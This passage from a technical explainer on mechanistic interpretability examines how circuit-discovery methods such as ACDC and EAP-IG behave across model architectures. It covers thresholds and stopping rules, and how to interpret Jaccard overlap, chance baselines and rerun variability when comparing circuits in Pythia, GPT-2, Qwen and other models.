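Here x_l is the residual stream entering layer l, and LN is a normalisation step. The attention heads and the MLP block both read x_l, so a head can't affect the MLP block in its own layer. If the source circuit in GPT-2 contains an edge from head 9.9 to the MLP block of layer 9, Pythia can't have a corresponding edge within one layer. A search might instead find a head that feeds the MLP block one layer later, which could be the same mechanism fitted to a different architecture.

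Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh writes the output of head i as

Attn_i = softmax( Q_i K_g(i)ᵀ / √d ) V_g(i)

where g(i) is the group that head i belongs to and d is the size of a head. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two key-value heads, so six query heads use each set. The query heads can still attend to different tokens and write different outputs, which makes it reasonable to treat each as a node. CircuitKIT's total of 364 nodes for this model fits that choice, since 28 layers of 12 heads and one MLP block make 364.

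The inputs are harder to divide. If edges go separately into queries, keys and values, each layer of this model has 12 query inputs, 2 key inputs and 2 value inputs, or 16 in total, whereas a layer with 12 ordinary heads would have 36. Software could instead give every query head its own copy of the shared keys and values. The search could then corrupt a key for one query head and leave it clean for another that shares it, although in normal use both heads always receive the same key.

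The choice of unit also affects how concentrated a circuit appears. In all three Qwen2.5 models that Venkatesh tested, removing one head was enough to cause 80% of the possible damage on IOI, while the Pythia models needed two to five removals. He explains that removing one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it. One removal therefore disables six or seven query heads in Qwen but only one in Pythia, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe.

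Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen models use gated MLP blocks. A hidden unit in an ordinary MLP block applies a nonlinear function to one number, while a gated unit computes two numbers, g and u, and multiplies u by a function of g. The graph stays the same if the whole block is one node, but a finer graph needs separate edges into g and u.

Gating can also affect gradient estimates when the block stays whole. If the unit is simplified to g × u, and corrupting an edge lowers both g and u from 1 to 0, the product falls by 1. EAP adds the two slopes at the clean value and estimates a fall of 2, while averaging the slopes along the path gives the correct fall of 1. EAP could therefore rank edges into a gated block too high, and a source model with ordinary MLP blocks wouldn't have this bias.

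### A larger model can have a smaller graph

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the following figures for its token-copying task. Width is the length of the vectors in the residual stream. The last three columns describe the circuit the researchers used to choose each model's threshold. The number of edges is calculated from the percentage.

| Model | Layers × heads | Width | Edges in graph | Threshold τ | Edges kept | KL divergence |
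|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 512 | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% (about 440) | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 768 | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% (about 1,400) | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 1,024 | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% (about 3,500) | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 2,048 | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% (about 940) | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 2,048 | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% (about 2,100) | 0.50 |

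Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m but an eighth as many edges. Its extra parameters are in wider vectors, and the number of edges doesn't depend on width. Pythia-1.4b also has wider vectors than Pythia-410m, and its graph is exactly the same size.

This makes a fixed edge budget hard to interpret. A circuit of 1,000 edges is 10% of the graph in Pythia-1b and 1.2% in Pythia-410m. That is about seven edges per component in Pythia-1b, which has 144 components, and two and a half in Pythia-410m, which has 408. A fixed percentage reverses the imbalance. Keeping 5% of the edges gives Pythia-1b about 500, or 3.5 per component, and Pythia-410m about 4,000, or 10 per component. Because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, no single budget can give both models the same percentage of edges and the same number of edges per component.

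Using the same ACDC threshold on both models can keep a signal in one circuit and drop it from the other, because the threshold applies to one edge at a time. Suppose losing a signal raises the KL divergence by 0.4 in both models, and the edges that carry the signal contribute equally and additively to that increase. If ten edges carry it in the first model, removing each one adds 0.04, so a threshold of 0.01 keeps them all. If 100 edges carry it in the second, removing each one adds only 0.004, so the search deletes them all, even though both models use the signal equally.

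### When should the search stop?

One option is to keep the same percentage of edges or components in both models. This makes the circuits easy to produce and describe, but their faithfulness can differ. If a few edges do the task in the source model, its circuit will also include edges that hardly matter. If the target model spreads the same computation over many edges, its circuit may leave out part of it. A comparison could then find extra components in one circuit and missing components in the other, even though both models use the same mechanism.

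A percentage can also suit one search method but not another. Seth and colleagues made six methods keep the same share of components for IOI in GPT-2 small. When they patched everything outside the circuit, ACDC's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21 and EAP-IG's had 1.00. They attribute ACDC's low score to forcing its edges into a fixed number of nodes, not to the search itself.

Another option is to require the same faithfulness and let the circuit size vary. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance. They scored edges with EAP-IG, added them greedily, and used binary search to find the cutoff. Binary search tests a size in the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if the circuit passes and in the upper half if it fails. They searched sizes from one edge to 5% of the model's edges. For a graph of 80,581 edges, that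 is about 4,000 possible sizes, so the search takes about 12 tests.

This rule makes circuit sizes comparable, and Tigges and colleagues found that size tended to increase with model size. But binary search can miss the smallest circuit that passes, because a bigger circuit doesn't always do better. A circuit of 100 edges might reach 85%, while one of 200 edges reaches only 75% because it includes heads that make the right answer less likely. A search that tested 200 edges first would move on to larger circuits and miss the 100-edge circuit.

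The 5% limit may be too strict for small models. With edges counted as in the table, 5% of Pythia-70m's graph is only 66 edges, while the ACDC circuit for copying in that model had about 440. The method and task were different, so this doesn't show that 66 edges would be too few for Tigges and colleagues. But if no circuit within the limit reaches 80%, the model could still have a larger one that does.

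The 80% threshold can make the circuits look different. Suppose both models use the same two pathways. In the source model, the stronger pathway supplies 85% of the performance, so the search can stop there and omit the other. In the target model, it supplies only 75%, so the search has to add part of the second. The target's circuit then seems to contain an additional role, although the models differ only in how much each pathway contributes. Repeating the comparison at 70% and 90% would reveal this.

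The third option is to try many thresholds and weigh circuit size against closeness to the full model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC at 11 logarithmically spaced thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001. For each model, the researchers plotted the percentage of edges kept against the KL divergence, discarded any circuit if another was both smaller and closer to the full model, and chose one threshold from those that remained. They made this choice on a control set of prompts whose tokens were sampled according to their frequency in the training data, then used the same threshold for all the model's other prompt sets.

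Within one model, this rule works well because the prompt sets share a threshold, so separate tuning can't explain the differences between their circuits. Across models, it doesn't hold circuit size or faithfulness constant. Pythia-410m's circuit keeps 4.3% of edges at a divergence of 0.29, while Pythia-1b's keeps 9.4% at 0.48. A role that appears only in Pythia-410m's circuit might be missing from Pythia-1b, or the search might have deleted it because the chosen threshold allowed a larger divergence.

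In the sweep, moving one step up or down the list of thresholds changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three, but it hardly affected the paper's tests of whether edges found on one set of prompts also help on others. The thresholds for Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b are two steps apart, so if each step has its usual effect, using Pythia-1b's threshold on Pythia-410m would shrink the circuit to between a ninth and a quarter of its size.

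### Software and computing time

A search method that works on the first model may not run properly on the new one. In preliminary tests for *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the original ACDC code failed on Pythia because its performance measure collapsed, so the researchers used the AutoCircuit library instead. Comparing their circuits with those that Conmy and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would therefore mean comparing two implementations as well as two models.

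Rerunning the search on the source model with the new software can help separate the effects of changing the software from those of changing the model. Seth and colleagues did a version of this check for IOI in GPT-2 small. Of EAP-IG's 15 top-scoring components, nine were among the 15 heads they took as the known circuit. If the same software found few known heads in a new model, a researcher could compare that result with this figure.

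Computing time limits how carefully one can make the other choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used 736 GPU-hours, or nearly 10 for each final circuit, and limited the number of thresholds and repeated searches for that reason. Search time also depends on the size of the graph. ACDC has to test eight times as many edges in Pythia-410m as in Pythia-1b. If the time for each test is proportional to the number of parameters, searching the smaller model takes about three times as long.

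Gradient methods are much faster than ACDC, but compute can still limit a study. Seth and colleagues' IOI run in GPT-2 small took 87 seconds with EAP-IG and 55 minutes with ACDC, including evaluation. Tigges and colleagues still left Pythia-6.9b and Pythia-12b out of their circuit searches because of the compute needed to search many training checkpoints. They also used only 70 IOI prompts, partly because that number fitted more easily into GPU memory.

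### One method on six model families

Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six models from different families, changing only the model's name. They used IOI and the greater-than task, with 256 prompts for each search and another 256 for evaluation. A search took between 86 seconds (GPT-2 small on greater-than) and 366 seconds (Phi-2 on IOI).

They measured faithfulness both by patching from the corrupted prompt and by zero ablation. They also repeated each search on three samples of prompts and measured the circuits' overlap with the Jaccard index (the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number found in either).

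| Model | IOI: patching | IOI: ablation | IOI: overlap | Greater-than: patching | Greater-than: ablation | Greater-than: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
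| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The high patching scores are weak evidence that the search found the particular components that do the task, because the circuits contain most of the model. The search used a "sparsity" of 0.3, meaning it removed 30% of the components and kept the other 70%. In Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, the circuit contains 371 of 528 nodes.

The random baselines are more informative. Every circuit beat a random selection of components of the same size. In seven of the 12 cases, the random selection scored zero or below, so it could no longer do the task at all. In the other five, the circuit scored between 1.2 and 7.2 times as high as the random selection. The weakest result was for IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where a random 70% of the components scored about 83% as high as the circuit.

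Large circuits also inflate the overlap figures. If two circuits each contained a random 70% of the components, they would share 49% of all components on average, and 91% would be in at least one circuit, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.54. The measured values of 0.80 to 0.92 are clearly higher, but they need to be judged against this chance level of 0.54 rather than against 0.

The ablation scores vary far more across models than the patching scores. On IOI they range from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2, though the circuits keep almost the same percentage of components. Seth and colleagues attribute the spread to ablation's known sensitivity to the replacement values. It might also mean that Gemma's computation depends on more components, but results at a single circuit size can't distinguish the two explanations. The run shows that EAP-IG works across these architectures in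 minutes. Seth and colleagues didn't compare the circuits of different models with each other, and the circuits would have to keep far fewer components for that comparison to be worthwhile.

### What to publish with a circuit

To compare two circuits, a reader needs to know how each search was set up. As an example, the table below records the setup for the control-set circuits that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used to choose its thresholds, with Pythia-410m as the source model and Pythia-1b as the target.

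| Setting | Pythia-410m | Pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy a token from earlier in a random sequence | Same |
| Corrupted prompt | Random tokens in place of the five repeated ones | Same |
| Full model's accuracy | At least 92.9% | At least 92.9% |
| Nodes | 384 heads, 24 MLP blocks | 128 heads, 16 MLP blocks |
| Inputs per component | One (queries, keys and values together) | Same |
| Edges within a layer | None | None |
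| Edges in graph | 80,581 | 10,009 |
| Token positions | One decision per edge, for all positions | Same |
| Search and software | ACDC in AutoCircuit | Same |
| Measure | KL divergence at the final position | Same |
| Values on deleted edges | From the corrupted prompt | Same |
| Prompts | 256 for the search, 225 others for scoring | Same |
| Stopping rule | Threshold chosen from a sweep of 11 | Same |
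| Threshold | 0.00025 | 0.00158 |
| Edges kept | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| KL divergence | 0.29 | 0.48 |

For EAP-IG, the record would need to include the variant, the number of steps and, in place of the threshold, whether the edges came from top-k selection or a greedy search. In either case, researchers should also publish the software version, the random seeds and the full list of edges from every repeated search. If they also publish the scores or the results at other thresholds, a reader can rebuild the circuits at a different cutoff.

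The two circuits differ in how closely they match their models. Lowering the threshold on Pythia-1b until its circuit's divergence from the full model is near 0.29 would show whether any role missing from the circuit returns.

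## How is the overlap between two circuits counted?

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to list the components and edges of each and count what the lists have in common. This works only if a label such as "head 9.9" refers to the same part of the model in both lists, as it does when one model performs two tasks. Even then, the result depends on whether one counts components or edges, and on what one divides the count by.

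### The measures on one small pair of circuits

An example model has two layers, each with two heads, and no MLP blocks. Heads A and B are in the first layer, and C and D are in the second. The full graph has 13 edges, including a direct one from input to output. Searches on two tasks return circuit P, with five edges, and circuit Q, with eight. The scores are invented and given as absolute values.

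| Edge | Score in P | Score in Q |
|---|---|---|
| input → A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| input → B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| input → D | not in P | 0.1 |
| A → C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A → D | not in P | 0.1 |
| B → C | 0.1 | not in Q |
| B → D | not in P | 0.3 |
| C → output | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D → output | not in P | 0.2 |

In symbols, the Jaccard index (which some papers call intersection over union) is

J(P, Q) = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|

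The circuits share four edges, and nine edges appear in at least one of them, so the edge Jaccard is 4/9 = 0.44. P uses heads A, B and C, while Q uses all four heads, so the node Jaccard is 3/4 = 0.75. Every circuit contains the input and the output, and counting them as nodes too would raise the node Jaccard to 5/6 = 0.83.

Another way to measure overlap is the share of one circuit's edges that the other contains. Q contains 4/5 = 0.80 of P's edges, and P contains 4/8 = 0.50 of Q's. These fractions are called precision and recall when one circuit is taken as correct. If P is a hand-traced reference circuit and Q is the circuit the search found, precision is 0.50 (the share of found edges that are in the reference) and recall is 0.80 (the share of reference edges that the search found).

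These names fit only if the reference circuit is right. If it lacks an edge that the model uses, finding that edge lowers precision. For instance, the hand-found IOI circuit excludes MLP blocks, so Hanna and colleagues had to leave MLP blocks out of the count when they scored their circuits against it.

Score-weighted Jaccard gives strong edges more influence. A common form adds up the smaller of the two scores for every edge, does the same for the larger, and divides:

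J_w(P, Q) = Σ min(p_e, q_e) / Σ max(p_e, q_e)

Here p_e and q_e are the scores of edge e, and an edge missing from a circuit scores 0. The result is 1.8/2.9 = 0.62, higher than the plain 0.44 because P and Q share the strongest edges.

This measure requires scores on a common scale. If the second task doubled every score in Q, the result would fall to 0.41, even though the relative importance of Q's edges would not change. Dividing each circuit's scores by their total fixes this and gives 0.56 with or without the doubling. Removing the signs creates another problem, because an edge that helps on one task and hurts on the other then counts as agreement.

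### What chance and size do to the Jaccard index

The chance level of 0.54 in the previous section, for circuits that keep 70% of the components, is one case of a general formula. If two circuits each keep a random fraction p of a graph's edges, a given edge is in both with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

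This is a ratio of averages, which in a large graph nearly equals the average ratio. If the circuits keep different fractions, p and q, the expression becomes pq / (p + q − pq).

The ACDC circuits for token copying in the previous section kept 32.9% of the edges in Pythia-70m and 2.6% in Pythia-1.4b. Two random circuits of the same size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.20 in Pythia-70m and 0.013 in Pythia-1.4b. A measured overlap of 0.20 would therefore be no better than chance in Pythia-70m but 15 times the chance level in Pythia-1.4b.

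Unequal sizes limit the index from above. Two circuits can't share more edges than the smaller one has, and together they have at least as many as the larger one, so

J ≤ size of the smaller circuit / size of the larger circuit

For example, all nine heads in ACDC's circuit for IOI are also in the 26-head circuit traced by hand. The Jaccard index is only 9/26 = 0.35, but that is the highest score any nine-head circuit could get against this one. Reporting precision (1.0) and recall (0.35) makes it clear that the search found no wrong heads but missed 17 of the 26.

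Two random circuits the same sizes as P and Q would have an edge Jaccard of about 0.31, and the highest possible value for those sizes is 5/8 = 0.625. The measured value of 0.44 lies between the two. The node Jaccard of 0.75 is not evidence that the circuits are similar, because Q contains every head in the model and any three-head circuit would score 0.75 against it.

Hanna and colleagues test whether an overlap could be due to chance. If a graph has N elements, one circuit has K of them and the other has n, the probability that a random choice of n shares exactly k is

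C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding this up for the observed k and everything above it gives the probability of an overlap at least that large. For the edges of P and Q it is 406/1287, or about 0.32, so sharing four edges is unremarkable.

Circuits in a real model can easily overlap more than chance would predict. In GPT-2 small, two random circuits of 300 edges would share about three edges and have a Jaccard index near 0.005. Hanna and colleagues often found edge overlaps between 0.05 and 0.15 for tasks with little in common. Some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter for many tasks. An overlap far above the random level can therefore be ordinary, and the overlap between unrelated tasks is a more demanding baseline.

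### Why components overlap more than edges

Two circuits that share an edge must share the components at both ends, but they can share components without sharing any edges. If one circuit has only the edges A → C and B → D and another has only A → D and B → C, their node Jaccard is 1 and their edge Jaccard is 0. Edge Jaccard can also be higher than node Jaccard when two circuits share a densely connected core and each has several unshared components with one edge apiece, but this is less common.

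An example comes from Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. "LLM-as-a-judge" means using a language model to grade text. They searched for the circuits behind such judgments with a variant of EAP that also scores edges between different token positions, and then ignored the positions when counting overlap. For Gemma-3-12B, they kept each task's 200 top-scoring edges and found these node overlaps:

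| Pair of judging tasks | Node Jaccard |
|---|---|
| Is a sentence grammatical? / Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.61 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? / How similar are two sentences? | 0.62 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? / How good is an open-ended response? | 0.49 |

Edge overlap was only 0.16 to 0.42 across six pairs of tasks. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the tasks use the same components, but information passes between those components along partly different edges.

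Part of the gap arises because a circuit of a few hundred edges includes a much larger fraction of the model's components than of its edges, so chance overlap is higher for components. Figures from a separate check on the same model, also with 200 edges, imply that 99% of random circuits had a Jaccard index below about 0.10 for components and 0.0025 for edges. The lower edge overlap can therefore be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the higher component overlap.

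The random baseline depends on which edges the random circuits are drawn from. In another check with the same model and number of edges, the 99% level for edges was 0.058, more than 20 times as high. The random circuits presumably came from a smaller pool of edges, which makes chance overlap more likely. The formula p/(2 − p) has the same problem, because p depends on whether the researcher counts every edge in the model or only those that a search could plausibly have selected.

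Feldhus and colleagues also used containment. They identified a set of components that each model uses both to rate text on a scale and to sort it into categories, then measured how much of this set also appears in the model's circuit for verifying factual claims. That circuit may contain many other components, which would lower the Jaccard index but are irrelevant to this question.

At 200 edges per circuit, the claim-checking circuit contained 92% of the set in Gemma-3-12B and 49% in Qwen2.5-7B, against about 5% by chance. Doubling the number of prompt pairs from 100 to 200 changed these figures to 78% and 64%. The share was still higher in Gemma, but the gap shrank from 43 percentage points to 14, so its size is quite uncertain.

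### When the labels can be matched directly

Direct counting is valid for three kinds of comparison: two tasks in the same model, two checkpoints from the same training run (copies of the model saved at different times), and a base model and its fine-tuned version. In the first case, the weights are identical. In the other two, further training turned one set of weights into the other, so head 4.6 in the later model developed from head 4.6 in the earlier one.

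Two models trained separately from different random starting weights don't qualify, even if they have the same architecture, because their head numbers are arbitrary.

Even a head with a continuous history can change function during training. Tigges and colleagues followed individual heads in Pythia-160m over 300 billion training tokens. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped acting as a successor head (which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), just as head 11.0 began to perform more of that function. When one head replaces another, the node overlap falls even if the model still solves the task in the same way.

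### Overlap during Pythia's training

Tigges and colleagues measured this turnover for whole circuits. They ran EAP-IG at 154 checkpoints of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks: IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and a gendered-pronoun task in which the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". They then computed the node Jaccard between circuits at different checkpoints and smoothed the results.

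They describe the smoothed value as a checkpoint's similarity to all earlier ones, with recent checkpoints counting most. The formula they print is simpler:

x̂_t = 0.5 · x_(t−1) + 0.5 · x_t

where x_t is the Jaccard similarity at checkpoint t. This averages only the latest two values. To include the whole history, the first term would have to be the previous smoothed value, x̂_(t−1), which would give past values weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A missing hat in the printed formula may be all that separates the two versions.

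Either way, smoothing makes sudden changes look smaller. If the raw similarity runs 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, the lowest smoothed value is 0.5. Two checkpoints after the drop, the printed formula is back at 0.8, while the version that uses the whole history has only reached about 0.73.

The charts show that circuits in larger models were generally more stable, with higher average similarity and fewer sharp drops. The 70-million and 160-million-parameter models were the most volatile. Stability didn't always increase over time, since the gendered-pronoun circuit still changed substantially late in training.

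Tigges and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's circuit with the final one. Node similarity fluctuated more in this unsmoothed comparison but rose over time. Score-weighted edge similarity climbed more steadily and stayed high towards the end. One likely reason for the difference is that components with scores near the cutoff keep entering and leaving the circuit. Each such change counts fully in the node Jaccard similarity but very little in the weighted edge similarity.

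Circuit size may account for some of the instability. Under the researchers' 80% performance rule, the number of components could vary a lot between checkpoints. If a circuit grew from 40 components to 80 without losing any, the Jaccard index between the two versions would be only 0.5. Plotting the share of the earlier circuit that remains in the later one would distinguish growth from replacement.

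### Overlap doesn't ensure faithfulness

A circuit can contain most of the right nodes and edges and still not work. Removing input → A and input → B from circuit P leaves three of its five edges, for an edge Jaccard of 0.6 with the original. The remaining edges still touch A, B and C, so the node Jaccard is 1. But no clean input reaches any of the heads, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.

One real example is the EAP circuit for IOI that had most of the hand-found components but a faithfulness of 0%. Hanna and colleagues found another when they compared EAP and EAP-IG circuits for subject-verb agreement with a circuit based on exact patching. From about 250 edges upward, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the exact one, but its faithfulness was poor while EAP-IG's was good. They again suspect that the cause is the missing edge from the input to the first MLP block.

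They also tested whether overlap shows that a model uses the same mechanism for two tasks. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness and ran it on the other tasks. If two tasks rely on the same mechanism, each task's circuit should work on the other task's prompts.

At first sight, overlap predicts this well. Its correlation with faithfulness across tasks was 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But much of that comes from the extremes, where circuits share almost nothing and fail on each other's tasks, or share a lot and succeed. In the middle, similar overlaps went with very different results:

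| Pair of tasks | Node Jaccard | Faithfulness on each other's task |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a capital's country / naming a category | 0.58 | 0.61 for the category circuit on capitals, 0.2 for the reverse |
| Greater-than with prices / greater-than with number sequences | 0.64 | High in both directions |

The Jaccard index can't reproduce the first row, because it has the same value in both directions. The category circuit is much larger than the others, so it is more likely to include the parts another task relies on. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried containment, which depends on direction. It captured the category circuit's wide coverage but introduced new errors, such as overstating how similar the greater-than tasks are to category naming.

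They suggest that a measure weighted by edge importance might do better, and they encourage researchers to publish edge scores so that others can compute one. Weighting would help if the missing edges had high scores, but a missing edge would still lower the overlap only partly, even if losing it broke the circuit. In the example above, the damaged circuit no longer works but still has a score-weighted Jaccard of 1.4/2.2 = 0.64 with P. Detecting that failure requires running the circuit, so overlap can supplement a faithfulness test but can't replace it.

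### What a 78% overlap means

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared GPT-2 medium's circuits for IOI and Colored Objects, a task where the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. They traced both circuits by path patching, which measures the effect of one component on another along a chosen route, and kept the 2% most important heads at each stage. Their reported overlap, 25 of 32 heads (78%), is one of the highest between different tasks.

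The 32 appears to be the number of heads in at least one of the two circuits, which would make 78% a Jaccard index. The IOI circuit has four heads that the Colored Objects circuit lacks (three inhibition heads and a negative name mover), and the Colored Objects circuit has three "content gatherer" heads of its own. Adding the 25 shared heads gives 32. On that reading, the shared heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the Colored Objects circuit. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would have a Jaccard index of about 0.04.

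For contrast, Merullo and colleagues found that the greater-than circuit shares 4 of its 18 components, or 22%, with the Colored Objects circuit. This is a share of the greater-than circuit alone, so it isn't comparable with the 78%. If the Colored Objects circuit has 28 heads, the Jaccard index is 4/42, or about 0.10.

The 22% of heads that differ between IOI and Colored Objects mostly belong to one step, which controls where the name movers attend. In IOI, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, whereas in Colored Objects the content gatherers direct them towards the right colour. When the researchers made the three inhibition heads and the negative name mover act on Colored Objects as they do on IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap, because it shows that the shared heads respond to the same signal on both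 tasks.

Merullo and colleagues warn against relying on the number. They say that measuring circuit similarity exactly is a very complex problem that they don't try to solve fully, partly because researchers have no well-defined rule for which components belong in a circuit. A cutoff other than 2%, or a different division into stages, could change the number.

The same method gave much lower overlaps in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But when they examined how the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behave on Colored Objects, they found that four act as mover heads on both tasks and one acts as a negative mover on both.

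## How much of a measured similarity or difference comes from the method itself?

When a researcher repeats a search on the same model and task, the resulting circuits usually differ. Rerun similarity is the overlap between them. Since the model hasn't changed, the differences come from the prompts, the settings or the search, and similar differences would appear between two models with identical mechanisms. Circuits can also resemble each other for reasons largely unrelated to the task, because a model uses some components for almost everything.

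### Redrawing the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as a statistical estimate and measured how much it varies. They first used exact patching to measure the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. EAP's estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. A search averages these scores over its prompts, so whether it includes an edge near the cutoff can depend on which prompts the researcher used.

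To see what this does to whole circuits, they made 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, which repeated some prompts and left out others. They ran EAP-IG on every dataset and computed the Jaccard index for each pair of circuits. The mean was 0.67 for IOI in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, the mean ranged from 0.33 to 0.69 across three tasks.

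GPT-2 small scored a perfect 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, apparently because its circuit had only one edge. Many of the other circuits are also small, so changing a single edge can shift the index a lot. In a seven-edge circuit, replacing one edge lowers the index from 1.00 to 6/8 = 0.75.

Circuits from new prompts agreed with each other more than circuits from redrawn prompts did, with a mean similarity of 0.88 for IOI in GPT-2 small. This is surprising, because new prompts should vary at least as much as redrawn ones. The two experiments probably differed in some other way. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits from redrawn prompts disagreed with the full model's answer 66% of the time, while those from new prompts disagreed 15% of the time. So neither 0.67 nor 0.88 is a firm estimate of how similar GPT-2 small's circuits are across reruns.

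Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small: how they resampled the prompts, estimated the scores, combined them across prompts, replaced activations and pruned the graph. This produced 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 42 appeared in more than half, and only four appeared in more than 80%. (A caption in the paper gives seven for the last figure, but the list of frequencies has seven edges above 70% and four above 80%.)

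Some of the lowest overlaps between settings come from differences in circuit size. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, one variant of EAP-IG returned 448 edges and the reference circuit had seven. Their Jaccard index was 0.016, or 7/448, which is the highest value possible for those sizes, so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges. But in the instruction-tuned model, greater-than circuits of 10 and 28 edges had an index of 0.086, which means they shared only three edges, so size alone doesn't explain the low overlap.

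The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. This threshold needs a correction for circuit size, because a one-edge circuit can pass it easily, and so would circuits that each contain a random 90% of the model's edges, since their expected index is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82.

### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a similar test of ACDC and adds a comparison that shows how easily one could mistake ordinary variation for a finding. The researchers used the token-copying task and sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. Each prompt used words from only one band, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth set, used as a control, drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. Copying a rare word follows the same rule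 as copying a common one, so the researchers had no obvious reason to expect different mechanisms.

They ran ACDC three times on each of five prompt sets in each of five models, sampling new words and prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the average edge overlap between runs on the same band and on different bands. The last three columns show the overlap expected by chance between random circuits, p/(2 − p), where p is the average share of edges kept.

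| Model | Edges kept | Same band | Different bands | Chance level | Same band ÷ chance | Same band, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.183 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.066 | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.022 | 19.8 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.048 | 10.0 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.014 | 27.1 | 0.38 |

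In Pythia-1.4b, two ACDC runs on the same kind of words, rare or common, overlap by only 0.385. One run on rare words and one on common words typically overlap by about 0.37, and someone who made only those two runs might well conclude that the model copies the two kinds of words differently. In every model, overlap is only 0.013 to 0.032 higher when both runs use the same kind of words. This gap is statistically reliable, so word frequency does influence which edges ACDC keeps, but repeating the search changes far more of them.

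ACDC's raw overlap is about twice as high in Pythia-70m (0.795) as in Pythia-1.4b (0.385), but the chance level is also much higher in Pythia-70m. Relative to chance, ACDC is more repeatable in Pythia-1.4b, where the overlap is 27 times the chance level, than in Pythia-70m, where it is about 4 times.

The rescaled column uses a different correction:

(J − J_chance) / (1 − J_chance)

The rescaled value is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical circuits, and it ranks Pythia-70m first again. The ratio measures how surprising the overlap would be if the edges were random, while the rescaled value measures how far the overlap moves from chance towards full agreement. Neither correction is wrong, so the data don't support a single ranking of the models. It is safer to use the same-band figures as a baseline within each model.

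### Different edges, same performance

The researchers then tested whether the structural differences matter by running each circuit on the other bands' prompts. In the four larger models, circuits got 88% to 96% of prompts right on average with words from their own band and 86% to 95% with words from other bands. Circuits from separate runs on the same band were just as interchangeable: a circuit's accuracy on another run's test prompts was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own test prompts.

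A shared core of edges explains most of this. Edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five prompt sets recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, since in Pythia-1.4b those edges alone retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. ACDC's arbitrary choice between redundant edges would explain this loss, because a necessary connection can run through one edge in some circuits and another edge in the rest.

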